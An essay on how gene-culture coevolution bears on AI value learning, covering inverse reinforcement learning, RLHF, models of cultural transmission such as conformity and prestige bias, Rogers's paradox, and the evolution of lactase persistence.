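# Gene-culture coevolution and the changing target of AI value learning

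## What value learning aims at, and four ways the aim can shift

Value learning is an approach to AI safety in which an AI system infers what people value from evidence such as their choices, ratings or writing, and then adopts the result as its own goal. The usual alternative is for programmers to write the goal down in advance, which is easy for chess and very hard for anything as broad as "help people". A page on value learning at LessWrong, a discussion site for AI safety, credits the proposal to Daniel Dewey's 2011 paper *Learning What to Value*. Dewey suggested giving an agent a set of possible utility functions, which assign each outcome a number for how good it is, and a probability for each function. The agent revises the probabilities as it observes more, and picks the action with the highest expected value across the set.

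Research on gene-culture coevolution concerns the origin of the values that a value-learning agent would learn. Biologists and anthropologists in this field hold that people inherit culture as well as genes, and that each changes the other over time. If they are right, human values have changed and are still changing, so the target of value learning, meaning whatever the learner ought to match, may move during learning.

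### Two standard forms

Inverse reinforcement learning infers values from behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, which gives a number for each action in each situation, and the system finds by trial and error the behaviour that collects the most reward. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell reversed the problem in 2000, according to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Rawat and Rust (2026). In their version, the system starts from a record of a person's behaviour, assumes the person was trying to collect as much reward as possible, and searches for a reward function that would make sense of the behaviour. It can then apply that function in situations the person never faced. In the largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of, researchers at Google Maps fitted a function with 360 million parameters to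 110 million trips, to capture how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 percent.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the other standard form, starts from judgements. A chatbot produces two answers to the same request and a person marks the better one. Developers use many such comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer people will prefer. They then train the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that both forms assume people choose roughly as if they were maximising some hidden utility. The most common formula makes the probability of a choice proportional to exp(β × expected utility), where β stands for how reliably the person picks the better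 option. At β = 0 the choices are random, and as β grows they approach perfect consistency. With β = 1, an answer worth one unit more than its rival should win about 73 percent of comparisons, and an answer worth two units more about 88 percent, so developers can infer the utilities from the win rates. Among the variants, direct preference optimisation trains the chatbot on the comparisons without a separate reward model, and Constitutional AI generates the feedback from written principles.

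Evidence of either sort leaves room for more than one answer. Take a commuter who crosses the same bridge to the office every morning. She may want to reach the office, or she may simply like the bridge, and for as long as the bridge leads to the office both explanations fit. Rawat and Rust give the general form of the problem. If a reward function r explains some behaviour, then so does every function of the form

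r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · E[h(s′)] − h(s)

Here s is the present situation, a the action, s′ the situation that follows, γ the discount on future rewards, and h any rule that assigns a number to each situation. The added terms add reward for entering a situation and subtract it for leaving, so over a whole course of action they cancel, except for a starting amount that no choice affects. But they cancel only while actions lead to the same results as before. Once the environment changes, the best actions under r and r′ can differ, and we can't tell from the old record which of the two was right.

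A partial remedy is to observe the same agent in two sufficiently different environments. Rawat and Rust report a proof by Cao and colleagues that this fixes the rewards up to a constant. The person's competence is also ambiguous. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a result by Armstrong and Mindermann showing that even a learner that favours simple explanations cannot rule out, from behaviour alone, that people systematically do the opposite of what they want.

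### Preferences, values and norms

"What people value" can mean several things. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient*, repeats the philosopher Iason Gabriel's list of possible targets: instructions, intentions, preferences, interests and values. Some proposals go further, such as coherent extrapolated volition, which targets what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. The most useful distinction for discussing evolution and culture is between preferences, values and norms.

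Suppose a man buys a bottle of red wine on his way to dinner at a friend's house. He ranks red above white, which is a preference. He also cares about being generous to his friends, which is a value. And because guests who arrive empty-handed make a poor impression where he lives, he is following a norm, a shared standard whose breach others disapprove of or punish. The shop's records contain only the purchase, which any of the three could explain. Suppose he then moves to a country where guests bring nothing. He stops buying wine if he was only following the norm, but if he cares about generosity, he looks for another way to show it.

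In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) similarly define values as what people care about and norms as shared rules or expectations that guide behaviour. They object that a preference ranking can reflect anything that influences a choice, including habit, addiction, social pressure and passing fads. Somebody who puts career before relationships looks the same in the data whether the cause is ambition or pressure from others. Written statements have a similar problem, since people who contribute a slogan such as "Family Values" may be stating a considered position on child welfare or showing which side they are on. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that people construct their preferences from values and reasons as situations arise, so preferences shift with context and over time. A system that matches preferences therefore tracks a product of values rather than the values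 themselves, and much of what produces those preferences is learned from other people.

### Culture as a second inheritance

Culture, in this literature, means information that affects behaviour and that people acquire from one another by imitation, teaching or other social learning. Recipes and the belief that guests should eat first are both culture. Gene-culture coevolution is the process in which culture changes which genes natural selection favours, and genes change which culture people learn. The usual example of culture acting on genes is the ability of some adults to digest milk, which spread among peoples who kept dairy animals. Genes act on culture when, for example, an inborn liking for sweet food helps some recipes catch on.

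The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cultural Evolution* (2007) dates the research tradition to the 1970s and early 1980s. Brinitzer (2024), in *Historicizing the liberal antiracism of Cultural Evolution*, traces it to an American dispute about race and intelligence. In 1969 the psychologist Arthur Jensen argued that genes best explained the gap in IQ scores between Black and white Americans. The geneticists Walter Bodmer and Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza replied in 1970 that the data could not settle the matter, and that the environment, including a cultural inheritance going back to slavery, could account for the gap. Separating the two influences would require a theory of how culture passes from person to person. Cavalli-Sforza gave a talk on the problem at Stanford during the 1971–72 academic year. Marcus Feldman, a young mathematical biologist, stayed afterward to ask technical questions,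 and the two began to meet several evenings a week.

They published their first two models in 1973, both described in *Half a century of quantitative cultural evolution* (Fogarty, Kandler and colleagues, 2024). One tracked the average and spread of a trait in a population, and compared children who learn from their parents with children who learn from randomly chosen members of the group. The other calculated how closely relatives should resemble each other when parents pass on both genes and learned traits. That model matters for any claim about inborn values, because a family resemblance that looks genetic may be partly cultural.

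Edward O. Wilson, who had studied animal societies, wrote in 1978 that "genes hold culture on a leash". Buskes (2016) explains in *Light Will be Thrown* that Wilson meant evolved dispositions limit how a culture can develop, and a culture that strays too far gets pulled back or dies out. In 1981 Wilson and Charles Lumsden published a model in which genes and culture influence each other. The model still centred on what they called epigenetic rules, regularities of mental development, rooted in the genes, that incline people towards some choices over others. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books called their claims exaggerated and judged one of the main ones sound but hardly original.

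Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson gave culture more independence. They began in the 1970s at the University of California, Davis, where Richerson was teaching human ecology and could find no good account of how cultural adaptations arise. Their early models treat genes and culture as two players in a game over survival and reproduction. They argued that predicting what a cultural animal will do requires knowing its genes, its environment and its "culture-type". Their 1985 book, *Culture and the Evolutionary Process*, defines culture as the transmission by teaching and imitation of "knowledge, values, and other factors that influence behavior". The term "dual inheritance theory" comes from this work. Richerson told Brinitzer that he and Boyd saw genes and culture as more or less equal processes, and that this was "radically different" from Wilson's view.

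If genes keep culture on a short leash, biology would narrow what people can come to value, and a value-learning system could infer much about its target from human biology. If culture has as much influence as genes, the same biology is compatible with many different sets of values, and the system has to learn which set people hold and detect when it changes.

### One custom, four changes

A change in behaviour can begin in genes, environment or culture-type, the three factors Boyd and Richerson list. A group's behaviour can also change in a fourth way, when the group itself changes. Food sharing can illustrate all four. Fogarty and colleagues report that extensive sharing among foragers of the Congo Basin persists across generations through cultural transmission. In a hypothetical camp with a similar custom, a hunter who kills a large animal divides the meat among all the households. An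 observer returns years later and finds that hunters keep most of it.

Perhaps circumstances have changed and the values have not, as in the example of the commuter's bridge. People in the camp care that nobody goes hungry. When meat spoiled within days, giving away the surplus was the best use for it, and the hunter got a share of the next man's kill in return. Now that traders have brought a freezer, a household can store the meat and share it with everyone in a bad month, so storing it serves the old value better. A system that had learned "divide the kill at once" as the value would keep recommending that practice after the reason for it had gone.

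Or the learned values have changed. Children in the camp have grown up around traders who think food belongs to whoever obtained it, and they have come to think so too. They would keep the meat with or without a freezer. Such a change can happen within a generation without anyone changing their mind, if the old keep their convictions and the young acquire different ones.

Inherited dispositions could also have changed, but only if the observer stayed away for a very long time. Suppose, for illustration, that people differ genetically in how readily they take to sharing, and that those who share less raise slightly more children. Geneticists measure such an advantage by the selection coefficient, the proportional gain in reproduction per generation. On the simplest model, a variant with a coefficient of 0.01 takes about 460 generations, more than ten thousand years, to go from 1 percent of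 the gene pool to half of it. Many genes would contribute to a trait like this, however, and selection need not be the cause of the change. *Not by Selection Alone* (Kasser, Lala and colleagues, 2025) argues that research on gene-culture coevolution has paid too little attention to migration and to drift, which is random change in how common a variant is.

Finally, the observer may be counting different people. Say the camp had 100 adults, 90 of whom thought that meat should be shared, and 100 farmers have since settled there, 30 of whom think so. Support has fallen from 90 percent to 60, although no one has changed their mind or taught their children anything new. Support would fall by the same amount if the farmers lived in a neighbouring village and the observer decided to include them. AI developers make a similar decision whenever they choose whose ratings to collect.

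In all four cases the record shows less meat changing hands, but a value learner should respond differently to each. After the freezer arrives, it should keep its model of the values and correct its model of the world. When the young have learned new values, it must decide whether to follow them. Edelman and colleagues would ask how the change came about, because they distinguish changes that people would endorse on reflection from those produced by pressure or manipulation. Genetic change is too slow to matter for keeping a system up to date, but it matters to anyone who hopes to treat human nature as fixed. No amount of data about the camp can determine whether the farmers should count.

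One change can also lead to another. A freezer leads households to store meat, children who grow up with stored meat learn that keeping it is normal, and if the custom lasts long enough, it may alter which dispositions help people leave the most descendants. This weakens the remedy of watching people in two environments, because Cao and colleagues' proof assumes that the rewards stay the same in both, and a new environment often changes people's values.

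### Two questions for value learning

One question is whether a stable human nature can serve as the target, or at least as a fixed point of reference for it. *Mammalian Value Systems* (2016) offers a qualified version of this idea. It informally divides human values into values shared with other mammals, the workings of human cognition, and several thousand years of social and cultural evolution. A learner needs a rough initial assumption about what it is looking for, and the paper proposes starting with the mammalian part and filling in the rest from observation. Tzeng and Dignum (2025), in *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values*, start from the opposite premise, that values are not innate and are shaped by culture, society and personal experience. Even so, they recommend the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of universal values as a starting point, while granting that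 it may overstate how universal those values are. The dispute is therefore more about whether what recurs across societies is specific enough to guide action than about whether anything recurs.

AI systems might also shift the target they are learning. Culture both reflects and shapes what people prefer, as *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) observes, and an AI system that talks with many people takes part in that shaping. Großmann calls the result "performative target shift", in which a system's actions alter the preferences and values by which people later judge it. Suppose households in the camp begin asking an AI assistant what to do with their meat. The assistant has learned from recent choices that most people keep it, so it suggests the freezer. Some households that would have shared their meat take the advice, their children grow up in homes that keep it, and the next round of data shows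 even more people keeping theirs. Better inference from the data would not by itself correct this, because the assistant would be accurately measuring values it had helped produce.

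## How culture is passed on and changes

In the hypothetical camp where hunters once divided every kill, children learned from others that dividing was right, and their own children may learn otherwise. Researchers on cultural evolution study such changes by looking at the alternative versions of a belief, habit or value, which they call variants. They record what share of people hold each variant and calculate what the shares will be after another round of learning. The result depends on where new variants come from, whom people learn from, and what they favour when they copy. It also bears on how far a group's values can move from where they began, which the main theories of culture disagree about.

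### New variants and the people who pass them on

New cultural variants begin as mistakes, as when a child misunderstands a rule, or as inventions, as when somebody changes a rule to solve a problem. Genetic mutations almost always arise regardless of whether they would be useful. *Model 2*, a chapter of an online tutorial on simulating cultural evolution, notes that people can aim an invention at a particular problem, and that features of human thinking can push new variants in a consistent direction. Consistent errors can change a culture even if nobody prefers the result. If 5 percent of those who hold the old version misremember it as the new one in each round, and nobody makes the opposite mistake, the new version spreads from 0 to about 40 percent of people in ten rounds.

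Children may learn from their parents (vertical transmission), from other adults (oblique) or from one another (horizontal). A parent can pass a value to a few children, but a teacher or a popular classmate can pass one to dozens, so the route affects how fast values change.

It is hard to tell how much children learn from their parents. McElreath and Strimling (2008), in *When Natural Selection Favors Imitation of Parents*, judged the evidence ambiguous because parents and children share genes and usually a community as well. For example, children eagerly learn language from people outside the family, but they still end up speaking like their parents because the neighbours speak the same way. In personality, children bear little or no resemblance to their parents once researchers account for genes. One of the better studies, Aunger's work on food taboos in the Ituri Forest of central Africa,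 suggested that people first learn their taboos from their parents and that exchanges among adults later change the pattern substantially. Deffner and McElreath (2022), in *When does selection favor learning from the old?*, cite research on hunter-gatherers in which children under five learned mainly from parents, and those between six and twelve from other adults and peers.

Natural selection could favour copying either parents or other adults. Parents have succeeded in reproducing, so in McElreath and Strimling's model copying a parent is advantageous when conditions are stable and the behaviour affects how many children people have. After a sudden change, copying other adults works better because useful new behaviour reaches the learner sooner. Deffner and McElreath ran a similar analysis for age. Old people have survived, which is some evidence in favour of their habits, but those habits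 may be out of date. In the simulations, a strong preference for copying the old evolved reliably only when learners sometimes failed to copy correctly, and copying the young could be advantageous where conditions changed often.

### Variants that people prefer

If each learner copies one person at random and 60 percent of the camp favours dividing meat, about 60 percent of the learners will too. The share will change only by chance, which has the largest effect in small groups. Copying will push the share in one direction only if people have a transmission bias, a tendency to copy some variants or some people more than others.

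The simplest bias is a preference for the variant itself, which researchers call direct or content bias. A story may be more memorable than its rival, or a tool easier to use. Let p be the share of people who hold the preferred variant and p′ the share after one more round of copying. Everyone meets one other person at random, and those who already hold the preferred variant keep it. Those who hold the alternative, a share of 1 − p, meet a holder of the preferred variant with probability p, and then switch with probability B, the strength of the bias. Adding the switchers to the existing holders gives

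p′ = p + Bp(1 − p)

*Model 3*, from the same tutorial, derives this equation with s in place of B. If B is 0.1, one in ten such meetings makes a convert. A variant that starts at 10 percent then gains 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.9 of a percentage point, in the first round and passes 50 percent in the 23rd. Growth is fastest at 50 percent, when a holder and a non-holder are most likely to meet, and slows as fewer people remain to convert. It is also slow at the start, and getting from 1 percent to 10 takes about 25 rounds. A round of copying can take a week instead of a generation, so a modest bias can change a culture far faster than selection changes genes.

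The share of adopters follows an S-shaped curve over time. Henrich (2001) argued that such curves, common in records of how innovations spread, point to biased copying because individual learning does not generally produce them. *Model 3* cautions that purely individual learning sometimes produces an S-curve too. A survey in which an attitude rises along an S-curve therefore can't show whether people copied it from each other or reached it on their own.

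The copied trait can be a preference. *Enhanced "Green Nudging"* (2025) models the spread of a taste for environmentally friendly goods. Conventional goods are often cheaper and better supported, so a taste for them is easier to acquire, and in every round some people with green tastes switch to it. B measures how readily people adopt a variant, regardless of whether they would endorse it on reflection.

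### Copying the majority

Conformity, in the technical sense, favours whichever variant is already common. If 70 percent of people hold a view, someone who copies a person at random adopts it with probability 0.7, and a conformist adopts it with a higher probability.

In Boyd and Richerson's version, which *Model 5* sets out, each learner observes three people at random. If all three agree, the learner does as they do. If two favour dividing meat and one favours keeping it, the learner chooses dividing with probability 2/3 + D/3, where D is the strength of conformity, from 0 for random copying to 1 for always following the majority. Let p be the share who favour dividing. A learner meets a two-to-one majority for dividing with probability 3p²(1 − p), and a two-to-one majority for keeping with probability 3p(1 − p)². Conformity raises the chance of choosing dividing by D/3 when the majority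 favours it and lowers the chance by D/3 when the majority favours keeping. Put together, this gives

p′ = p + Dp(1 − p)(2p − 1)

The last factor is positive when p is above one half and negative when it is below. With D = 0.2, a variant at 60 percent gains 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.2, or about one percentage point, and rises to about 61 percent. A variant at 40 percent loses the same amount and falls to about 39 percent. Shares of 0, 50 and 100 percent do not change, but any slight deviation from 50 percent grows and moves the share towards 0 or 100 percent.

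Both biases can act on the same variant. If their effects add, a preferred variant spreads only when B + D(2p − 1) is above zero. With B = 0.1 and D = 0.2, this means its share p must be above 25 percent. At 20 percent the variant dies out even though people prefer it, and at 30 percent it takes over, so a small change in share near the threshold can change the outcome for the whole population. *A cultural evolutionary theory that explains both gradual and punctuated change* reports a related pattern in simulations, where strong conformity made improvements arrive in sudden jumps.

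Conformity can also keep neighbouring groups different. Henrich and Boyd (1998), in *The Evolution of Conformist Transmission and the Emergence of Between-Group Differences*, imagine two cultures that disagree about the right bride price, a payment to the bride's family. In each, 95 percent of people learn from their own community and 5 percent from the other. With unbiased copying, each group's average moves 5 percent of the way towards the other's every generation, so about half the difference is gone in seven generations. Real cultural boundaries often survive much more contact than that. If learners favour the local majority, they adopt outside views less often than they encounter them, so both customs can persist. Neighbouring groups can then hold opposite values despite sharing the same human psychology.

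Henrich and Boyd also asked whether natural selection would produce conformists. Where useful behaviour has become common locally, copying the majority is a good way to acquire it. The evolutionary psychologist John Tooby objected that conformists would be stuck with old habits whenever the environment changed. In simulations where the environment varied over time as well as from place to place, conformity still evolved under a broad range of conditions.

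Showing that people conform in this strict sense is harder than showing that they follow others. Most studies test for an S-shaped relation between the size of a majority and the chance that a person copies it. In *Conformity cannot be identified based on population-level signatures* (2016), Acerbi, van Leeuwen and colleagues simulated populations without a conformist bias and found the same relation under plausible conditions. *Sigmoidal Acquisition Curves Are Good Indicators of Conformist Transmission* (2018) defends the test, partly by arguing that when everyone prefers the same variant, the curve bends in only one direction instead of forming an S.

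### Prestige, and variants that harm their carriers

People also choose whom to copy. Someone who wants to hunt well may copy the hunter who brings home the most meat (success bias) or the hunter others defer to (prestige bias). Deference is a useful clue when results are hard to see. It can also build on itself, since each new admirer gives the next person a reason to pay attention. *Prestige bias in cultural evolutionary dynamics* (2024) adds prestige to Boyd and Richerson's older model of success bias, and treats it as a process of choosing role models within a single generation.

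*Model 4* classes these as indirect biases, because the learner chooses a person to copy and acquires that person's variant as a result. A young hunter often can't tell which of an admired hunter's habits help him catch game, so he may copy the man's arrows, prayers and opinions about marriage. In the simulations of *Variable Cultural Acquisition Costs Constrain Cumulative Cultural Evolution*, learners who copied everything from the most successful individual picked up poor traits along with good ones, and built up a less complex culture than learners who picked the best version of each trait separately.

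A variant can spread this way even if it harms the people who carry it. Neither equation above has a term for how many children anyone has. If young people learn from adults in general, a person with no children can pass on a value as well as a parent of six. Boyd and Richerson suggested that this helps explain falling birth rates in industrial societies. People who put off having children to study and work more often reach positions where others copy them, and their preference for small families spreads along with their other traits. A variant that kills its carriers young spreads less easily, because they can't be copied after they die, but it can still spread if the bias in its favour outweighs the deaths. The fact that a value is common is therefore weak evidence that it benefits the people who hold it.

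### Why natural selection would favour copying

Copying can spread harmful behaviour, so its evolution needs explaining. In *The cultural niche*, Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011) argue that nobody could work out alone what people need to know to live in most places. In 1846 Sir John Franklin's Arctic expedition became trapped in the ice at King William Island, where the Netsilik, an Inuit people, had lived for centuries. The crew had a large library and had set out with three years' food, but they all died. The Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen, who spent two winters there from 1903, learned from the Netsilik how to make skin clothing, hunt seals and manage dog sleds, and his crew survived. Such knowledge is also easy to lose. In the 1820s an epidemic apparently killed the older Polar Inuit of Greenland, who knew how to make kayaks and bows. The survivors remembered these tools but could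 not recreate them, and went without for about forty years until migrants from Baffin Island reintroduced them.

Rogers (1988), in *Does Biology Constrain Culture?*, showed that copying alone does not guarantee such benefits. He imagined a species, the snerdwump, in which some individuals learn directly from the environment, at some loss of fitness (relative reproductive success), and others copy a member of the previous generation. *Model 18* gives a numerical version. Everyone starts with a fitness of 1, correct behaviour adds 1, and learning individually subtracts 0.2. Individual learners find the correct behaviour half the time, so their average fitness is 1 + 0.5 − 0.2 = 1.3. The environment stays the same from one generation to the next with probability 0.9, and when it changes, all earlier behaviour becomes wrong.

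The first copier, surrounded by individual learners, gets the right behaviour with probability 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and averages 1.45. Copiers therefore multiply, and more of them copy other copiers. Fewer individuals keep track of the environment, and the share of the population with the right behaviour falls to a third. Copiers then average 1 + 0.9 × 1/3 = 1.3, the same as individual learners, and their share levels off at about 83 percent. The population has acquired culture but is no better off than before, a result biologists call Rogers's paradox.

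Selection would not favour copying if the environment changed too often. With these numbers, a lone copier does better than individual learners only if the environment stays the same in more than 60 percent of generations, and that figure is higher when individual learning takes less effort. In the simulations of *Representational capacity shapes both the "whether" and "how" of social learning* (2026), selection for copying also depended on the learner's mental capacity and was strongest at intermediate levels. Copying other people's beliefs was sometimes harmful.

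In the best-known reply to Rogers, *Critical social learning*, Enquist, Eriksson and Ghirlanda (2007) proposed a learner who copies first and explores only if the copied behaviour proves unsatisfactory. With the numbers above, a population of such learners would average about 1.87. The strategy holds up unless copying is very inaccurate, copying carries a much larger fitness penalty than exploring, or the environment is highly variable. Deffner and McElreath found that adding age groups to the population does not remove the paradox, although copiers can then behave correctly more often, because people with useful habits live longer and pass them on. *Rogers' paradox recast and resolved* places learners on a map where they copy neighbours, and describes conditions in which pure copying does raise average fitness. Deffner and McElreath note that in the same model copying can also spread while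 lowering average fitness. In *The refinement paradox and cumulative cultural evolution*, Eriksson, Miu and colleagues (2024) ran a computer tournament in which programs could refine existing behaviour as well as learn it. They found that refinement favoured blind copying, because the benefits grew as everyone converged on a few much-improved behaviours.

Critical learning works only if the learner can tell that something has failed. Someone who eats a bad mushroom soon finds out, but there is no such test for the belief that a younger brother should obey an older one. With many values, people may therefore be closer to Rogers's copiers, and may keep a value long after the conditions that made it useful have gone. As for Wilson's leash, Rogers concluded that natural selection may constrain some human behaviours strongly and others hardly at all.

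### Reconstruction and evoked culture

All these models assume that a learner who copies a variant ends up with roughly that variant. Dan Sperber, Olivier Morin and other proponents of cultural attraction theory doubt this. They argue that a listener hears a few sentences and rebuilds the idea behind them, using her own memory, expectations and interests. The rebuilt versions tend to shift towards forms that people find easy to grasp or remember, called attractors. For instance, a folk tale may lose its odd details over many tellings but keep its wicked stepmother.

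A small calculation shows how attractors limit drift. Suppose an attitude can be placed on a numerical scale, and each learner's version differs from the one they copied by about one unit in a random direction. After a chain of 100 learners, the attitude will typically lie about 10 units from where it began, and nothing prevents it from going further. If each learner also moves it a fifth of the way towards an attractor, it will typically lie within about 1.7 units of the attractor, however long the chain. On this theory, values vary around a limited set of stable forms. But the attractors can move, because they depend on people's surroundings and existing beliefs as well as on evolved psychology.

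Henrich and Boyd (2002) answered with models in which individuals copy very inaccurately but the population still preserves its culture. One way learners can make up for copying errors is by observing several people. Suppose 90 percent of a group hold a value and learners misread one observation in ten. A learner who observes one person acquires the value 82 percent of the time, but one who follows the majority of five acquires it about 96 percent of the time. A contributor to Cognition and Culture's *'Cultural Evolution in the Digital Age' Book Club* suggests that the two sides may differ partly in emphasis, since neither believes that people copy blindly or that each generation starts afresh.

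Tooby and the psychologist Leda Cosmides put more weight on inborn structure. In their account, the mind contains many specialised programs that evolved to solve recurring problems, such as choosing a mate or trading favours, and different circumstances trigger different responses from the same programs. They call the resulting differences between groups evoked culture. Food sharing is one of their examples. When success in hunting depends on luck, sharing protects everyone against a bad week, so people everywhere should be disposed to share such food more widely than food that depends on effort. On this account, values can differ greatly between places, but only within the range of evolved responses, and they should closely track local conditions.

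This account has trouble explaining on its own why groups that live side by side differ. Henrich and Boyd point to the Amish farmers of Lancaster, Pennsylvania, who differ from their neighbours in religion, dress and child-rearing although they share the same land and have access to the same technology. Franklin's crew had the same evolved minds as the Netsilik and faced the same cold, but those conditions did not evoke the skill of hunting seals through the ice. That skill is technical knowledge, though, and a disposition to share or to punish cheats might need much less teaching. Tooby and Cosmides also accept that people learn a good deal from one another.

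The accounts give different predictions for what happens if the camp's freezer breaks and nobody can replace it. If the old custom was evoked culture, hunters should fairly soon go back to dividing their kills, even those who never saw it done. If sharing is an attractor, stories and rules about meat should drift back towards it over many retellings. If the custom rested on conformist copying, households may go on keeping their own meat and letting some of it spoil, until enough of them start sharing for the rest to copy them.

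## How culture changes genes: milk and other cases

Dairying is the best-documented case of a custom changing which genes natural selection favours. Researchers can use ancient DNA to date the spread of the genetic variants that let adults digest milk, estimate how strongly selection favoured them, and compare both with the archaeological record of milk use. Values leave no comparable record, so it matters how much we can infer about them from the milk case.

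### Lactase persistence

Babies digest the milk sugar lactose using lactase, a gut enzyme that splits it into two smaller sugars the body can absorb. Mammals, including most humans, normally make much less lactase after weaning. As adults, these people may get cramps, wind or diarrhoea from fresh milk. Adults who keep making the enzyme have a trait called lactase persistence.

In Europe the trait depends mainly on a single letter of DNA. Itan, Powell and colleagues (2009), in *The Origins of Lactase Persistence in Europe*, describe a position 13,910 letters before the start of the lactase gene, where most people in the world have a C and most northern Europeans have a T. The T version, written −13,910*T, affects the genetic switch that controls whether the body keeps producing lactase, but does not alter the enzyme itself. One copy, from either parent, is enough to give a person the trait.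 The variant's frequency, or share of all copies of that stretch of DNA, is 73 to 95 percent in the British Isles and Scandinavia and 6 to 36 percent in eastern and southern Europe.

Many African herders have lactase persistence without this variant and instead carry different mutations close by, such as a C at position −14,010. *Ancient proteins provide evidence of dairy consumption in eastern Africa* (Bleasdale, Richter and colleagues, 2021) reports that all five of the main variants occur in Africa today, and that three probably arose independently in the east or north-east of the continent. *Ancient DNA Analysis Reveals High Frequency of European Lactase Persistence Allele (T-13910)* (Krüttli, Bouwman and colleagues, 2014) counts at least five populations worldwide that evolved the trait separately. Chance or migration might make one such variant common, but chance is much less likely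 to have done the same for several mutations with the same effect, mostly among peoples with a history of herding. Something about herding therefore probably favoured them.

### The dairying hypothesis

The traditional explanation is that genes and culture reinforced each other. Adults who could digest fresh milk gained an advantage only where people kept dairy animals, and once such adults were common, dairying became more worthwhile. Researchers have suggested that milk helped because it supplies calories and protein, is available between harvests, and is often cleaner than the local water. In the north, where weak sunlight limits the vitamin D people make in their skin, milk might also have prevented calcium deficiency.

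A rival hypothesis proposed that people took up dairying where many adults could already digest milk. Ancient DNA counts against this, because the variant was rare or absent among the early farmers of central and eastern Europe.

Itan and colleagues simulated the variant's spread across Europe among hunter-gatherers, dairy farmers, and farmers who did not use milk. They kept the runs that best matched the arrival dates of farming and the variant's present frequencies. In those runs, selection began about 7,500 years ago between the central Balkans and central Europe, and the variant's selection coefficient among dairy farmers was roughly 10 percent, with plausible values from 5 to 16 percent. Because they gave the variant an advantage only among dairy farmers, they could estimate the size of that advantage but not test whether dairying caused it.

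### Pots, ancient DNA and half a million Britons

If milk drinking drove selection, the variant should have spread faster where and when people used more milk. Evershed and colleagues (2022) tested this prediction in *Dairying, diseases and the evolution of lactase persistence in Europe*. They compiled 6,899 animal fat residues from pottery at 554 archaeological sites, dating from 7000 BC to AD 1500. Carbon isotopes in the residues distinguish the milk fat of cattle, sheep and goats from their body fat. Milk use was widespread in Europe from the beginning of farming, though almost absent in Greece, and it rose and fell differently in each region.

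Evershed and colleagues traced the variant's history using published DNA from nearly 1,800 prehistoric people. The earliest known carrier lived around 4700 to 4600 BC, and the variant did not become common until about 2000 BC. By then people had been using milk for thousands of years, nearly all of them without the variant. They calculated that this genetic record would be no more probable if the strength of selection had risen and fallen with milk use than if it had been constant everywhere since farming began.

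Data on living people from UK Biobank, a health database covering about 500,000 people in Britain, gave another reason for doubt. Among participants, 92 percent of those without lactase persistence mainly used cow's milk, compared with 93 percent of those with it. Persistence had no meaningful relation to lifespan, number of children, vitamin D levels or bone density. Milk evidently does little harm to well-fed adults without lactase persistence.

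Milk could have done more harm to lactose-intolerant people in prehistory. In a famine, people may drink fresh milk because they have run out of other food, and diarrhoea that would inconvenience a healthy person can kill someone who is severely malnourished. Infectious disease could have had a similar effect in ordinary years, since people already losing fluid would lose more if they drank milk. Evershed and colleagues used swings in population size as a sign of famine and settlement density as a sign of exposure to disease, and estimated both from more than 110,000 radiocarbon dates. The genetic record was 689 times more probable if selection followed the population swings than if it was constant, and 284 times more probable if it followed settlement density.

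These ratios compare models, and nobody has direct evidence that people without the variant died more often in famines. A model based on sunlight also did better than constant selection, so the calcium explanation remains possible. But sunlight varies with latitude, so this result may only reflect where the variant began and how its carriers moved. All these explanations still require milk, because an adult who never drinks it gains nothing from the enzyme. The evidence counts against the narrower idea that more milk meant stronger selection. Culture also helped cause the famines and infections, because farming exposed people to crop failure, crowded them into larger settlements and brought them closer to animals.

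There is less evidence for the reverse influence, from genes to culture. If lactase persistence had encouraged dairying, one would expect people with the variant to be much more likely to drink milk, but in UK Biobank the difference is about one percentage point.

### Migration, fresh milk and yoghurt

South Asia produces more dairy than any other region, yet many of its people lack lactase persistence. Kerdoncuff, Marohn and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Evolution of Lactase Persistence*, analysed about 8,000 present-day and ancient genomes from India, Pakistan and Bangladesh. They estimated that about 45 percent of people in north India and Pakistan have the trait, but fewer than 7 percent in south India. Differences in ancestry from herders of the Eurasian Steppe account for almost all of this variation. These herders brought the −13,910*T variant when they mixed with local people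 about 3,500 years ago. In most groups, the variant is about as common as expected from their share of Steppe ancestry, with no sign of selection since.

The two herding peoples in the study are exceptions. The Toda of south India keep buffalo, and the Gujjar of Pakistan keep cattle and buffalo. Steppe herders contributed only 8 percent of the Toda's ancestry and 21 percent of the Gujjar's, but the variant has reached 61 percent in one group and 68 percent in the other, and about nine in ten people in both have lactase persistence. In simulations, chance alone almost never produced such high frequencies, even in populations that had shrunk severely. Kerdoncuff and colleagues estimate selection coefficients of 0.047 for the Toda and 0.033 for the Gujjar, compared with 0.018 for Europeans. The Toda estimate is less certain because having few founders can also shift frequencies substantially.

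These two groups complicate the famine and disease explanation. They probably suffered much the same famines and infections as their neighbours, in whom the variant shows no sign of selection. Unlike those neighbours, they live by herding, and they may have drunk more of their milk fresh. Fermenting milk into yoghurt or cheese reduces its lactose, and researchers can't tell from the fat in an ancient pot whether it held fresh milk or cheese. Evershed and colleagues' result for the total amount of milk therefore leaves open whether the amount of fresh milk mattered.

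Fermentation may also explain how whole societies came to depend on dairy without the genetic change. Most Mongolian and Central Asian herders lack lactase persistence. Bleasdale and colleagues examined hardened dental plaque from 41 ancient people in Sudan and Kenya and identified milk proteins in eight of them, the oldest from about 6,000 years ago. Those from Kenya whose DNA other researchers had tested carried none of the known variants. Among living peoples in the region, the Dinka regularly consume dairy although few have the trait. The trait is common among the Hadza, foragers with no known history of herding. Callaway (2022), in *How Humans' Ability to Digest Milk Evolved from Famine and Disease*, reports that researchers still need a better explanation for places such as the Mongolian steppe. Gut microbes that help break down lactose are another possible explanation.

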